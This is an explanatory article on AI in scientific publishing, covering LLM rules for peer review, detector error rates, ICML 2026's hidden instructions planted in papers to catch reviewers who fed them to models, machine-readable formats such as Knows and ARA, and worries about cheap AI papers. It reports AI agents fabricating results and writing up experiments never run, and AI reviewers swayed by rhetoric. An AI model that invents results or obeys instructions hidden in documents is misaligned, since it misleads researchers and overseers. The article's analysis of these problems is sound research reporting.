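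Even specialists interpret the rules on using LLMs in peer review differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR 2026 among the conferences that let reviewers use LLMs only to polish their reviews. Policies also differ on whether a reviewer may show a model the manuscript. Association for Computing Machinery conferences forbid it, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure.

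ICML 2026 had two policies on the use of LLMs in peer review. The conservative policy banned them at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points for the review or write the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

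### Why detectors misjudge polished reviews

To enforce a rule that allows polishing, organisers have to distinguish reviewers who asked a model to tidy their English from those who asked it for an opinion. Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can do this. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, when no LLM could have written them. They had models write reviews of the same papers from scratch, expand a human reviewer's main points into a full review, or polish a human review without changing its content.

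The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8%, respectively, of the reviews written entirely by models. Pangram flagged none of the unaided human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. But they also labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the AI-polished reviews as AI-written, although the rules allowed polishing.

As with papers, detectors mainly assess wording, and a polished review expresses a human's criticisms in a model's words. Reviews are also short. Most in the test fit into a single window, the stretch of text Pangram analyzes at one time, whereas a whole paper gives it many windows to compare. An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged also depends on which model did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

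Polishing a review with a model can also add content without the reviewer noticing. This happened more often when the reviewer attached the paper, did not ask the model to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit longer than the draft, because models tended to write up to the limit. Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews polished in these ways as AI-written. These labels are partly right, since some of the criticism did come from a model, but the reviewers had not meant to delegate any of it.

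Even a 3% error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a conference that allows AI polishing receives 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are AI-written, 600 are AI-polished and 300 are unaided. At its error rates, Pangram would flag about 98 of the AI-written reviews and 19 of the polished ones, so about one accusation in six would be false. If only 20 reviews were AI-written and the number of polished ones stayed the same, about half of the accusations would be false.

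The problem is reversed if a conference bans LLMs altogether. Reviewers who used one to polish their text would be breaking the rule, but most would go undetected, since Pangram classed 74.7% of polished reviews as human-written. Software that rewrites text to evade detectors makes this problem worse. After one such tool rewrote the polished reviews, GPTZero labelled 65.6% of them as AI-written.

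These errors also affect estimates of how common AI-written reviews are, and the true figure is unknown. Pangram's makers announced that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this is too high, because when AI had expanded a human's points into a review, Pangram labelled the result AI-written rather than mixed more than 90% of the time. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a new detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated. The new one classed only 5% that way, mostly because it counted ambiguous reviews as human text refined by a model.

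ICML 2026 used a more reliable method to catch reviewers who broke its rules by copying from an LLM. In each paper under the conservative policy, the organisers hid instructions for a model to include two particular phrases in its answer, chosen at random from about 170,000. A person would not normally notice these instructions, but a model would read them. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM and copied its output. People checked every flagged case, and the organisers put the chance of even one false positive among roughly 53,000 reviews at about one in 10,000. They found 398 offenders who had submitted papers of their own and rejected 497 of those papers.

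This method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban. Reviewers can avoid detection by deleting the phrases or by putting the model's ideas in their own words, and newer models may ignore the hidden instructions. Several ICML reviewers told Kim, Deng and colleagues that the trick was already obsolete.

### What the ICML trial can show

Kim, Deng and colleagues used ICML's two policies to run a randomised trial. Of the papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly switched 1,686 to the conservative one and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

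In a second comparison, they randomly assigned each reviewer who had no preference between the two policies to one of them. They then looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The scores were again nearly identical, and this time the area chairs saw no difference in quality.

Reviewers in the trial did not always follow their assigned policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after the conference. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms (24.2%), drafting part of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. The permissive policy did not cover some common uses, such as checking technical correctness.

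The true rates of rule-breaking are probably higher than the survey found. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, the organisers excluded people they had already caught, and 41% of the respondents who answered the question about awards had won one given to the top quarter of reviewers. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the results, but it can't correct for rule-breakers who didn't respond. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram classed only 48.2% of reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. Pangram rarely flags text written without AI, so this suggests that far more than 22.5% of reviewers used a model.

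A trial that compares policies can miss a real effect of AI use when reviewers in both groups use AI at similar rates. By Pangram's count, the permissive policy increased the share of reviews with signs of AI by about 13 percentage points. If using a model raised the score a reviewer gives by 0.4 points, the two groups' average scores would differ by 0.13 × 0.4, or about 0.05 points. The trial's margin of error for this comparison was about 0.07, so it could not have detected the effect.

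The margin matters less if the policies changed behaviour more than Pangram's figures suggest. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. With a gap that large, the same effect would have been easy to detect. But the survey included reviewers who had asked for the policy they got, so the gap among randomly assigned reviewers was probably smaller.

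The trial also can't show what happens when reviewers hand the whole review to a chatbot, because both policies prohibited it. It compared a ban with permission to get help with reading and wording, which are the least worrying uses. Equal acceptance rates don't prove that the conference accepted the right papers. If careless chatbot use led reviewers to overrate some weak papers and underrate an equal number of strong ones, the acceptance rate would stay the same.

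For an organiser choosing between the two policies, the trial suggests that allowing limited LLM help does not make reviewers noticeably more generous or harsher, and that a ban does not noticeably improve reviews. It also casts some doubt on reviewers' judgments of their own LLM use. Of those who used an LLM, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, but area chairs saw little or no difference between the policies.

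NeurIPS has designed an experiment for 2026 that should come closer to measuring LLM use directly. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that comes with more guidance. The LLM runs inside the conference's own reviewing system, which logs every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in. A volunteer assigned to work alone could still open a chatbot in another window, but the organisers will at least have a record of what the other two groups asked for and received.

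## Papers written for machines to read

AI reviewers, like human ones, mostly start from a PDF. The format fixes how each page looks in print, which suits people, who can skim the abstract, study a chart and skip the rest. But AI agents now read papers too, to answer questions about the literature or to repeat and extend an experiment. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed machine-readable papers, which set out claims, evidence and code in a fixed structure that software can query. Some would put a structured file beside the PDF, and others would replace the PDF.

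### What an agent loses in a PDF

Part of the difficulty is the layout. To find out how well our three researchers' method sorts medical images, an agent has to match a claim in the introduction to a table several pages later, work out what each column shows, and look up the competing methods in the reference list. Yu and Wang (2026) point out in *Knows* that every agent repeats this work on every paper, and that different agents may describe the same paper differently.

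Strong models handle the layout of papers fairly well, but they can't recover details that were never written down. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 23 machine-learning papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The PDFs fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings, such as how quickly a program adjusts during training, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Other requirements were stated, but in very few words; one paper's plan to test six methods on three series of tasks became 62 separate requirements.

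Public code can fill some of these gaps, and 15 of the 23 papers had it. Code shows what the researchers did, but seldom why they did it or which settings matter.

Papers also leave out most failures. Liu, Pei and colleagues analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research tasks and found that failed attempts used 90.2% of the money. The share may be quite different for human scientists. Still, if our three researchers spent a month on an approach that didn't work and never mentioned it, the next team may spend a month on it too.

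### Nanopublications, FAIR and RO-Crate

Researchers were trying to make science readable by machines long before LLMs. A nanopublication, an idea from around 2010, is a single statement that software can process, packaged with its source. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018), in *Nanopublications*, give an example about what birds eat. It has three parts:

- The assertion is that in 1962, in a conifer woodland, a hairy woodpecker ate a bark beetle.
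- The provenance is that this comes from a study in a paper published in 1985.
- The publication information is that a software tool made the nanopublication from a database attributed to Allen Hurlbert.

Each part consists of triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "organism 1 eats organism 2". Most terms have a permanent identifier, so a program can find every record about the same beetle even if authors used different names for it.

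A general claim is harder to encode in machine-readable form than a single observation. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) uses a template with five slots. For the claim that mutations in a gene called STX1B are associated with epilepsy, the slots hold the context (humans), the subject (a mutation in STX1B), a qualifier (frequently), the relation (occurs together with) and the object (epilepsy). The qualifier makes the author specify how often the claim holds, which prose can leave vague. "Generally", for example, means in at least 90% of cases.

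Eighteen people used this template to encode 15 published claims, which then went through review and appeared in a journal's special issue. Most did not find the process very difficult. But Bucur and colleagues had looked for technically minded authors, and nobody had to encode a new finding whose meaning was still in dispute.

In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) proposed that data and other research files should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR), by machines as well as people. *Workflow for health-related and brain data lifecycle* explains what this means in practice. Findable data have a permanent identifier, a good description and an entry in a searchable index. Accessible data need not be open to everyone, but the description should stay available even if the data disappear.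 Interoperable data use formats and vocabularies shared across the field, so a program can combine them with other data. Reusable data come with enough information for someone else to use them in a new setting.

RO-Crate is a way of packaging the files behind a piece of research, such as data and code, in one bundle with a machine-readable description. Neither FAIR nor RO-Crate covers a paper's argument. A dataset can meet all four FAIR principles and still not support the conclusion its authors drew from it.

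### Why few authors took them up

By 2018 there were 10.8 million nanopublications, but Kuhn and colleagues found only 41 distinct identifiers among the listed creators, some of which belonged to software tools. Most of the nanopublications came from programs that converted existing databases, mainly in the life sciences, rather than from ordinary researchers.

Yu and Wang attribute this to the effort of writing triples. Some supporters of nanopublications saw the problem early. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) called it "unrealistic in many cases" to require formal statements of scientific results, and proposed letting authors use English sentences instead.

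FAIR has had more success, partly because funders and journals increasingly require it. But *The challenges of research data management in cardiovascular science* argues that FAIR must become much easier to follow before most researchers will adopt it. Parkinson (2026) observes in *Writing science that humans and machines can read* that data have become far more machine-readable while papers lag behind.

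Encoding a paper is work its authors do for the benefit of strangers. Our three researchers could spend a day turning their findings into triples, but the committee that decides on their next job would give them no credit for it. Until recently, few programs could do much with the result either. LLMs have reduced the work and made the result more useful, since a model can draft the structured version in minutes and an agent can use it straight away.

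### Knows: a file beside the PDF

In April 2026 Yu and Wang proposed Knows, a format for a companion file that leaves the paper itself unchanged. The file is in YAML, a plain-text format that arranges names and values in indented lists. Here is a shortened, made-up record for our three researchers' paper:

```yaml
statements:
  - id: stmt:c1
    statement_type: claim
    text: Method A sorts test images more accurately than method B.
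  - id: stmt:l1
    statement_type: limitation
    text: All the images come from two hospitals.
evidence:
  - id: ev:e1
    evidence_type: table_result
    summary: A sorted 75 of 100 test images correctly and B sorted 70.
relations:
  - id: rel:r1
    subject_ref: stmt:c1
    predicate: supported_by
    object_ref: ev:e1
  - id: rel:r2
    subject_ref: stmt:c1
    predicate: limited_by
    object_ref: stmt:l1
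provenance:
  origin: author
  generated_at: '2026-12-01T00:00:00Z'
```

The statements can also include assumptions, methods and open questions. The relations connect everything by identifier, so an agent can find the test result (ev:e1) that supports the main claim (stmt:c1) without searching the text. A reviewer could attach a criticism to the same identifier. The provenance shows who or what made the record. A complete record also needs details such as the authors, the licence and the version.

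Software can draft a record from the manuscript, which leaves the author about 15 minutes of work on a typical conference paper. A linter then checks that the required fields are present and that every identifier resolves. If the record and the PDF give different numbers, the PDF takes precedence.

*paper.json* (2026) describes a similar companion file that also lists what its paper does not claim and gives a command to reproduce each figure. The list could stop an AI summary from extending a result from two hospitals to all hospitals.

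### Who gains from reading the record

Yu and Wang tested Knows with 140 questions about 20 classic papers from 14 disciplines. Six models answered from the PDF, from the record, or from the record with the PDF as a backup. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 19% of the questions correctly from the PDF and 47% from the record. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 25% from the PDF and 67% from the record. The four larger models gained nothing overall. With the record, one scored 10 points higher, one scored the same, and the other two scored 10 and 14 points lower.

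The small models' gains are less impressive than they look, because the test setup cut off long papers after about 8,000 tokens. On the longest papers, these models averaged 7% with the PDF and 64% with the record, but they did not receive most of the PDF. Yu and Wang acknowledge that the PDF scores mainly measured how much text the small models could handle.

The larger models gained efficiency, processing 63% to 86% fewer tokens with the record. Five of the six models scored highest when they read the record first and turned to the PDF if the record wasn't enough, although that test covered only 15 of the papers. A model that reads a short record can miss details, so a researcher who cares about one paper would still do better to have a strong model read the full text. Processing fewer tokens matters more to someone surveying thousands of papers.

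The test favoured the record. Claude Opus had written both the records and the questions, so the records probably contained the information needed to answer the questions. In a separate test, reviews written from the record linked between 64% and 91% of the weaknesses they raised to a specific claim, while reviews written from the PDF linked none. But Yu and Wang had asked only the models with the record to cite identifiers. They acknowledge both problems and plan a fairer comparison.

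### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

Liu, Pei and colleagues propose a more radical change in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, also from April 2026. In their scheme, the main product of research is a folder of files called an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), and software generates a paper from it when someone wants one. The folder has four layers:

- The logic layer holds the problem, the claims and the plan of each experiment. Every claim comes with the result that would show it to be false.
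- The code layer holds the programs, the software versions, and the settings with the reasons for choosing them.
- The trace layer is a branching history of questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends.
- The evidence layer holds the exact results and the logs.

If our three researchers had tried rotating their training images and found that accuracy fell, the trace would contain the idea, what went wrong and what they learned. Plans and results are in separate layers so that a checker can receive the code and the plan without the expected numbers, which it could otherwise copy.

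Few researchers would fill in such a folder by hand. Liu, Pei and colleagues therefore wrote the Live Research Manager, a set of instructions that anyone can load into an ordinary coding agent. At the end of each working session, the agent reviews the conversation, picks out the decisions, experiments and abandoned ideas, and files them in the right layer. It labels each entry as coming from the researcher, an AI suggestion, work the AI carried out, or the researcher's revision of an AI suggestion. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it.

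The manager holds new observations in a waiting area until the researcher shows signs of regarding them as settled. An explicit "yes, we'll go with that" counts, and so does moving to another topic without returning to the first for five turns of the conversation. This second rule seems too loose, since people also drop a subject because they forget it.

For the millions of existing papers, the ARA Compiler has an agent build the folder from the PDF and anything else available, such as public code. The agent cannot recover details that none of these sources contain. Its instructions forbid it to make anything up, but they also require every history to have at least eight entries, including at least one dead end. A paper's comparisons between versions of a method often supply one. When they don't, the agent might invent a dead end to meet the requirement, and Yang and colleagues' experiments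 with empty data files suggest that some models would.

An ARA then goes through three automated checks before people review it. First, software checks that the files are complete and the links between them work, which takes seconds. Next, an AI auditor reads the claims and judges whether the evidence fits them. Finally, an agent reruns small versions of the central experiments without seeing the reported results. Human reviewers then judge whether the work is new, important and well conceived.

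Liu, Pei and colleagues tested the auditor by planting 115 errors in 23 artifacts, and it caught 95 of them. It found every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every claim that was broader than its evidence, but only 5 of the 23 experiments attached to no real claim. Its grades were less reliable than its findings, and in 17 of the 23 cases it rounded its average up just far enough to recommend acceptance. They suggest that the model should only list problems, and that a fixed formula should turn the list into a verdict.

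### One claim, from statement to result

Liu, Pei and colleagues kept an ARA for their own paper, so a reader can follow one of its claims through the layers. Claim C06 is about the value of recording failures:

1. The statement is that the record of dead ends produces the largest gain in accuracy in the whole evaluation. The entry has the status "supported" and a label meaning that an AI carried out the work.
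2. The claim would be false if the record made a difference of less than ten percentage points on questions about failed approaches.
3. The experiment used 35 such questions about seven research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each one from the ARA and, separately, from an ordinary write-up with code. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.
4. The result was 81.4% with the ARA and 15.7% without it, a difference of 65.7 points.

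An ordinary paper might put these four items pages apart, and might leave out the condition in the second. Seeing them together also exposes a weakness in the claim. The ordinary write-up did not record the failures, so an agent reading it had almost no way to answer, and the ten-point condition was almost certain to be met. The experiment shows that agents can find recorded failures, but it was a poor test of how useful those records are.

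The example also shows how hard it is to keep such a record up to date. Describing their own artifact, Liu, Pei and colleagues count 114 entries in the history in one place and 94 in another. They also give two counts of the session logs, 38 and 36. The folder was probably still growing while they wrote. A conventional paper can have the same fault, but an agent that relies on a record is less likely to notice that it is out of date.

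### Better answers, or just more information

Agents answered 93.7% of the evaluation's 450 questions correctly with the ARA and 72.4% with the PDF and any public code. Questions about failures account for a small part of this gap. On 115 questions about details such as settings, the scores were 92.6% and 67.8%.

Most of this gain probably came from extra information, not from the format. Liu, Pei and colleagues built the ARAs from everything the other agents had, plus the experts' lists of requirements for the 23 papers and the logs of earlier attempts at the seven research tasks. A set of 230 questions about the 23 papers, all answerable from the PDF, comes closest to testing the format alone. Agents with ARAs scored 96.7% on these questions and the other agents scored 89.8%, a useful but much smaller gain.

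In the second test, agents tried to reproduce the experiments in 15 papers. They succeeded on 64.4% of the work, weighted by difficulty, with the ARA and 57.4% with the PDF and code. The ARA did better on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five, and its lead was largest on the hardest tasks. The same caution applies, because the ARAs drew on experts' lists of what a reproduction needs and the judge graded the agents against a list of requirements, so an agent with the ARA may have had something close to the marking scheme. Agents also made up results in one of the 15 runs with the ARA and in two of the runs with the PDF and code.

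The third test examined whether a record of failures helps an agent improve on earlier work. Both agents began with the same working solution to each of five machine-learning tasks and had eight hours to beat its score. The agent with the ARA made useful progress sooner on all five. On one task it settled on a good approach after nine minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to reach it. But the ARA agent finished ahead on only three tasks.

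On one of the other two tasks, writing a program to add up long lists of numbers quickly, the ARA agent stuck to a design that the record recommended. The agent without the record kept redesigning its program, found a compression method that no earlier attempt had used, and won. When Liu, Pei and colleagues repeated the two tasks the ARA agent had lost, using an older, weaker model, it won both.

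This agrees with the results for Knows, where the smallest models gained most. A list of what others have tried helps a lot when an agent would have few ideas of its own, but it can narrow the search of a more inventive agent. Liu, Pei and colleagues suggest labelling each recorded failure with the model that failed, because the idea may be worth trying again with a stronger model. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so a failure recorded in early 2026 may now reflect the model's limits more than a flaw in the idea. Five tasks are too few to settle the matter.

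### False claims in a tidy file

A record can be correctly formed and still be false. Yu and Wang planted errors in 15 Knows records to see what the linter would catch. It caught all 15 removed limitations, because each removal left a broken link. It caught none of the ten wrong numbers or the eight claims with inflated confidence, because those errors left the records correctly formed.

The made-up record above would also pass, though it doesn't show whether our three researchers tested one version of their method or tested five and reported the best. Picking the best of five could, by chance, account for the whole difference between 75 and 70 correct images. Yu and Wang describe a record as the author's assertion, not a certificate. They warn that a well-formed file with invented numbers could spread misinformation faster than ambiguous prose, because agents would take in the numbers automatically.

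Records of failure can mislead too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a common database where agents share negative results. A laboratory could log false failures there to steer its rivals away from a promising idea. The paper proposes that anyone who wants payment for a negative result should put down a deposit and lose it if an audit finds the result was fake, but concedes that this would favour rich institutions. Honestly reported failures can also be wrong, for instance because a sample was contaminated.

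### Errors added by the model

Most existing papers will have a structured version only if a model extracts one, and a model can make mistakes. When Yu and Wang had four models write Knows records in a single attempt, a strong model using those records answered only 23% to 50% of questions correctly. The records contained invented values and left out important claims. When Claude Opus wrote the records and could correct them after feedback from the linter, 88.6% of answers were correct. Newer models would presumably do better, but a strong model mixed up two values even in a record it had prepared carefully.

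In *Science should be machine-readable*, Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter (2026) describe running a system called OpenEval on every paper in the journal eLife. It extracted nearly two million claims from about 16,000 papers, and a model judged whether the evidence supported each one. *The next unit of science* (Requarth, 2026) reports that the model agreed with the journal's human reviewers 81% of the time and assessed 93% of the claims in a typical manuscript, while the reviewers covered 68%.

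The system can also connect papers whose authors don't know of each other. It found two eLife papers on how connections between brain cells weaken. In one, a certain receptor was necessary for the weakening, and in the other, whether it was necessary depended on the cells involved. Neither paper cited the other, because they dealt with different brain circuits.

An agreement rate of 81% is hard to interpret, since the human reviewers may have been wrong in some of the remaining cases. But across two million claims, even a small error rate means many thousands of wrong entries. Booeshaghi and colleagues concluded that scientists should publish results in machine-readable form from the start. Nobody would then have to guess what the author meant, provided the author checks the record. Someone who lets a chatbot fill in a reference list unchecked probably wouldn't check this record either.

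### Whether people can still read it

Tomašev and colleagues worry that human experts may be unable to understand the detailed logs of AI agents. If such logs became the main scientific record, people could no longer properly oversee the research, which would be most serious in sensitive fields. They propose storing the knowledge in one form and presenting it in another. Software would write papers on demand and save a fixed version at milestones so that scientists could discuss and cite the same text.

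This helps people read the research, but does less to help them check it. A paper written on demand is a model's summary of a record that the reader can't follow, so it may contain the errors that models make in summaries. Models are especially likely to drop small qualifications. In the essay experiment described earlier, a model asked to correct only the grammar removed a "perhaps". The ARA format deliberately leaves out hedges to save space, and is meant to replace them with a note of where each judgment came from. Knows has a separate field for how strongly the author asserts a claim. Either the note or the field could preserve the author's doubts, if someone fills it in and the model writing the summary uses it.

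Mathematicians have found that it works to publish a proof both as a conventional paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Readers go to the paper for the ideas and to the Lean version for certainty. In 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao published a paper proving an important case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Within three weeks, a team of contributors had also written the proof in Lean and found a minor error that people had missed. Requarth, who describes this case, points out that empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, so people need to be able to read the logs of laboratory work.

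Requarth also objects that if software generates the paper from the record, authors will miss the thinking that writing requires. Filling in a record might replace some of it, since an author has to state what result would prove a claim false, which many papers never do. But this is narrower than working out how all the results fit together, and an author who leaves the record to an agent does neither kind of thinking.

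### What authors would get out of it

The new formats reduce the effort that held back nanopublications, but they add little reward. The Live Research Manager takes almost no effort if the researcher works with a coding agent throughout the project, but that condition excludes a good deal of science. Tomašev and colleagues consider collecting the same information by monitoring human researchers at work, and warn that this would raise significant privacy problems.

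Many researchers would also prefer to keep their failures private. A public record of failed attempts helps competitors, and it might reveal that the published result was the best of five. Researchers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to take part. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying for negative results, but acknowledge that some people would then mass-produce meaningless failures for the money.

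Yu and Wang cite a public website with Knows records for more than ten thousand publications as a sign that the format is ready for wide use. Nanopublications are a reason for caution, because there were millions of them and hardly any had come from an author writing up a new result. Stronger evidence would be researchers starting to supply the files with their own papers. That will probably depend on journals and funders, as it did with FAIR.

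Some journals are interested in machine-readable papers. eLife's *Exploring AI's potential for improving research engagement* describes a prototype that broke ten neuroscience papers into 173 claims, linked to their data and code. The claims also link to one another, so if one doesn't hold up, readers can see which others depend on it. Software did 90% of the work. eLife is also helping to develop shared standards, including one that represents a paper as questions, claims and evidence.

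### Easier to catch or easier to make

The effect on bad papers would depend on what is wrong with them. Redundant papers would be much easier to catch. The six papers that linked chronic kidney disease to the same measure of diet and lifestyle would have had nearly the same entries in the five slots of the nanopublication template, so an editor's software could have matched them before review. Rewording a paper is enough to get it past plagiarism software, but it would not change these entries. An author could still describe the same disease with a different identifier, so the journal would have to check how authors fill in the slots.

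Machine-readable papers would make trivial papers easier to produce. The FAIR principles encourage the kind of open, well-described dataset that the formulaic health papers exploit, and an agent that can query structured claims could quickly list every pair of factors that nobody has yet published on. Trivial papers would be no easier to catch, since a claim can be clear and well supported but not worth making.

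How machine-readable papers affect fabrication depends largely on what journals require. A file containing only claims and summaries would help the fabricator more than the editor, because a model can invent the matching record along with the study, and claims neatly linked to evidence look more rigorous than prose. Fluent writing lost its value as a sign of careful work once it became easy to produce, and the same would happen to neat records.

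Raw logs and code are harder to fake, and an earlier audit found that an LLM was far better at spotting faults when it had them. The manager files each attempt at the end of its session, so it could also reveal that a researcher tried five versions and reported only the one that happened to work best. But researchers control the manager, and they could hide the other four attempts by making them in a session without it.

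The most demanding check is to have an agent rerun the experiments without seeing the reported numbers. This works only for experiments that run on a computer, and for now a failed rerun would be weak evidence against a paper. In the reproduction test, the agents failed on about a third of the work even with well-prepared ARAs of peer-reviewed papers. Stronger models should fail less often. But a formulaic health paper would pass easily, because its data are real and its analysis is simple to repeat.

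## The argument that cheap papers will crowd out careful work

Better records would make papers easier to check, but someone still has to spend time checking them. That cost is central to the main argument for alarm about AI in science, which holds that cheap papers will displace good ones as well as pile up beside them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has made it cheap to produce a passable paper, meaning one that looks sound enough to publish.
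2. Finding out whether a paper is right still takes a lot of skilled work.
3. Employers, funders and journals reward scientists for publishing papers and give them little for checking anyone else's.
4. Scientists will therefore publish more unchecked work, and careful work will get a smaller share of readers' attention, reviewers' time and academic jobs.

DSHR's Blog compares the problem to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with requests that take less effort to send than to answer. A few extra papers from each scientist could have the same effect, even if AI did good science and nobody cheated or meant any harm.

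### How cheap a passable paper is

A sceptic can point out that AI papers are not very cheap or very likely to pass peer review. FARS's papers cost about $1,120 each, and most scored well below a leading conference's acceptance threshold.

But an author who wants a publication can choose an easier venue or an easier kind of paper. Barnett and Spick (2026) report in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that AI agents can now produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes. Spick also worked on the count of papers that use open health datasets, of which journals have published thousands.

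The sceptics' case was stronger two years ago. In March 2024, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* looked at papers containing phrases that authors had evidently pasted in from a chatbot. Fewer than one article in 100,000 had them, and the piece accepted that many people wouldn't call this a crisis. But the count caught only authors who forgot to delete the chatbot's remarks, so it was never a good measure of AI use and is weak evidence about late 2026.

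*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), an economic model of the market for papers, explains why AI might favor careless work even though it also helps careful scientists. The model separates the effort of writing a paper from the independent work behind it, and assumes that AI reduces only the effort of writing. Suppose that writing takes 20 days and independent work takes 100. A careful paper then takes 120 days, six times as long as writing up whatever answer an AI gives. If writing falls to one day, the careful paper takes 101 times as long as the careless one. Both authors save 19 days per paper, but the careless one can now produce a paper every day.

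The assumption is too strong, because AI speeds up coding and analysis too. But collecting samples or following patients for five years takes about as long as before, so the gap should be widest in fields that depend on such work.

### Whether AI can do the checking

The most serious objection to this argument is that AI has also made checking papers cheap. AAAI's official AI reviews cost less than a dollar each, under a thousandth of the price of a FARS paper. DSHR's Blog proposes that journals train AI reviewers on their own past articles and use them to filter submissions before a person reads them. Email remains usable because software removes most spam in a similar way.

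An AI review costs so little because the reviewer mostly just reads the paper, and reading won't reveal every error. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents wrote up experiments they had never run. AI reviewers accepted 82% of these papers in the most successful set-up. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave the paper a score good enough for acceptance. In another study, researchers changed AI reviewers' scores by rewriting the rhetoric of papers without changing their content. An author can also run a similar reviewer privately and keep revising until it approves, so any cheap filter becomes less useful once people know about it.

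In *Scientific slop*, an article about genetics, Greenbaum (2026) adds that AI systems may confirm each other's mistakes. A system trained on successful papers learns what accepted work looks like, which is different from learning what is true. If a similar system then reviews its papers, neither has to check the claims against the world. Greenbaum thinks human scientists have a partial defence, because a researcher who distorts a statistic usually knows it and feels some guilt. Greenbaum expects AI to be enormously beneficial to the life sciences on balance, but worries that false results will enter the databases that doctors and other researchers rely on.

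In some fields the premise about checking is false or nearly false. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs no matter how many a model writes. Biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with protein structures determined by experiment. Greenbaum argues that checking gets harder as AI moves from predictions like these to proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. For one system, DeepScientist, most of the difficulty lay in sorting ideas. It generated more than 5,000, tested about 1,100 and ended up with 21 innovations.

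The effect on readers depends on whether writing or checking gets easier faster. In Kuhle's model, if writing a paper takes a tenth of the effort, authors write ten times as many. If each check then takes a fifth of the time, checking all the papers takes twice as much work, and readers are worse off. If each check takes a twentieth of the time, the total work halves. Mathematicians may be close to this second case for proofs written in Lean. A medical journal that receives papers reporting a hundred associations from the same public survey is probably in the first, since rerunning the analysis is quick but won't show how many other associations the authors tried.

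### Old incentives and an old complaint

The third premise has the most support, including from two prominent 2026 warnings about AI papers. One is *AI-Generated Scientific Papers: Crisis? What Crisis?* (Bernard, 2026), an editorial by Christophe Bernard, editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *eNeuro*. He argues that there is a crisis, and compares scientists to the man on the cover of the 1975 album *Crisis? What Crisis?*, who relaxes in a deckchair amid industrial wasteland. He blames paper mills, and behind them the committees and funders who count publications. He wants committees and funders to judge the quality of the work instead, and also calls for non-profit journals run by scholars, independent fraud detection and laws against paper mills.

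Bernard also argues that a mill's paper isn't science even if its analysis is valid, because nobody wondered about the question or struggled with the result. This is less convincing, since a patient who benefits from a correct finding has no reason to mind that nobody wondered about it. The better complaint is that such papers use up reviewers' time and rarely contain anything worth finding. Bernard admits there is no correct answer to what *eNeuro* should do with the ones it receives.

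David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, the two research-integrity specialists who commented on invented references, wrote *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (*American Scientist*, 2026). They begin by crediting AI with advances in fields from protein chemistry to ecology. They argue that science already had an overtaxed publishing system and a publish-or-perish culture, which suited content mills and predatory publishers. In their view, AI turns scattered individual misdeeds into an industrial pipeline.

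A sceptic may ask why AI should break a system that has survived the same incentives for so long. Editors were complaining about unmanageable numbers of manuscripts in the early 19th century, and peer review arose partly in response, according to The Atlantic's *Science Is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Kevin Gross, a statistician at North Carolina State University, told UW News that scientists have lamented the state of peer review for decades. They blame its recent troubles on causes including larger and looser scientific communities, the many new journals commercial publishers have launched, and the pandemic. They also point out that most authors want a good reputation and so have strong reasons to get their results right.

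These points show that AI did not create the problem, but AI could still make it much worse. The old temptation to publish weak papers has more effect when writing one takes an afternoon instead of three months. Concern for their reputation also restrains authors only if somebody is likely to find their mistakes.

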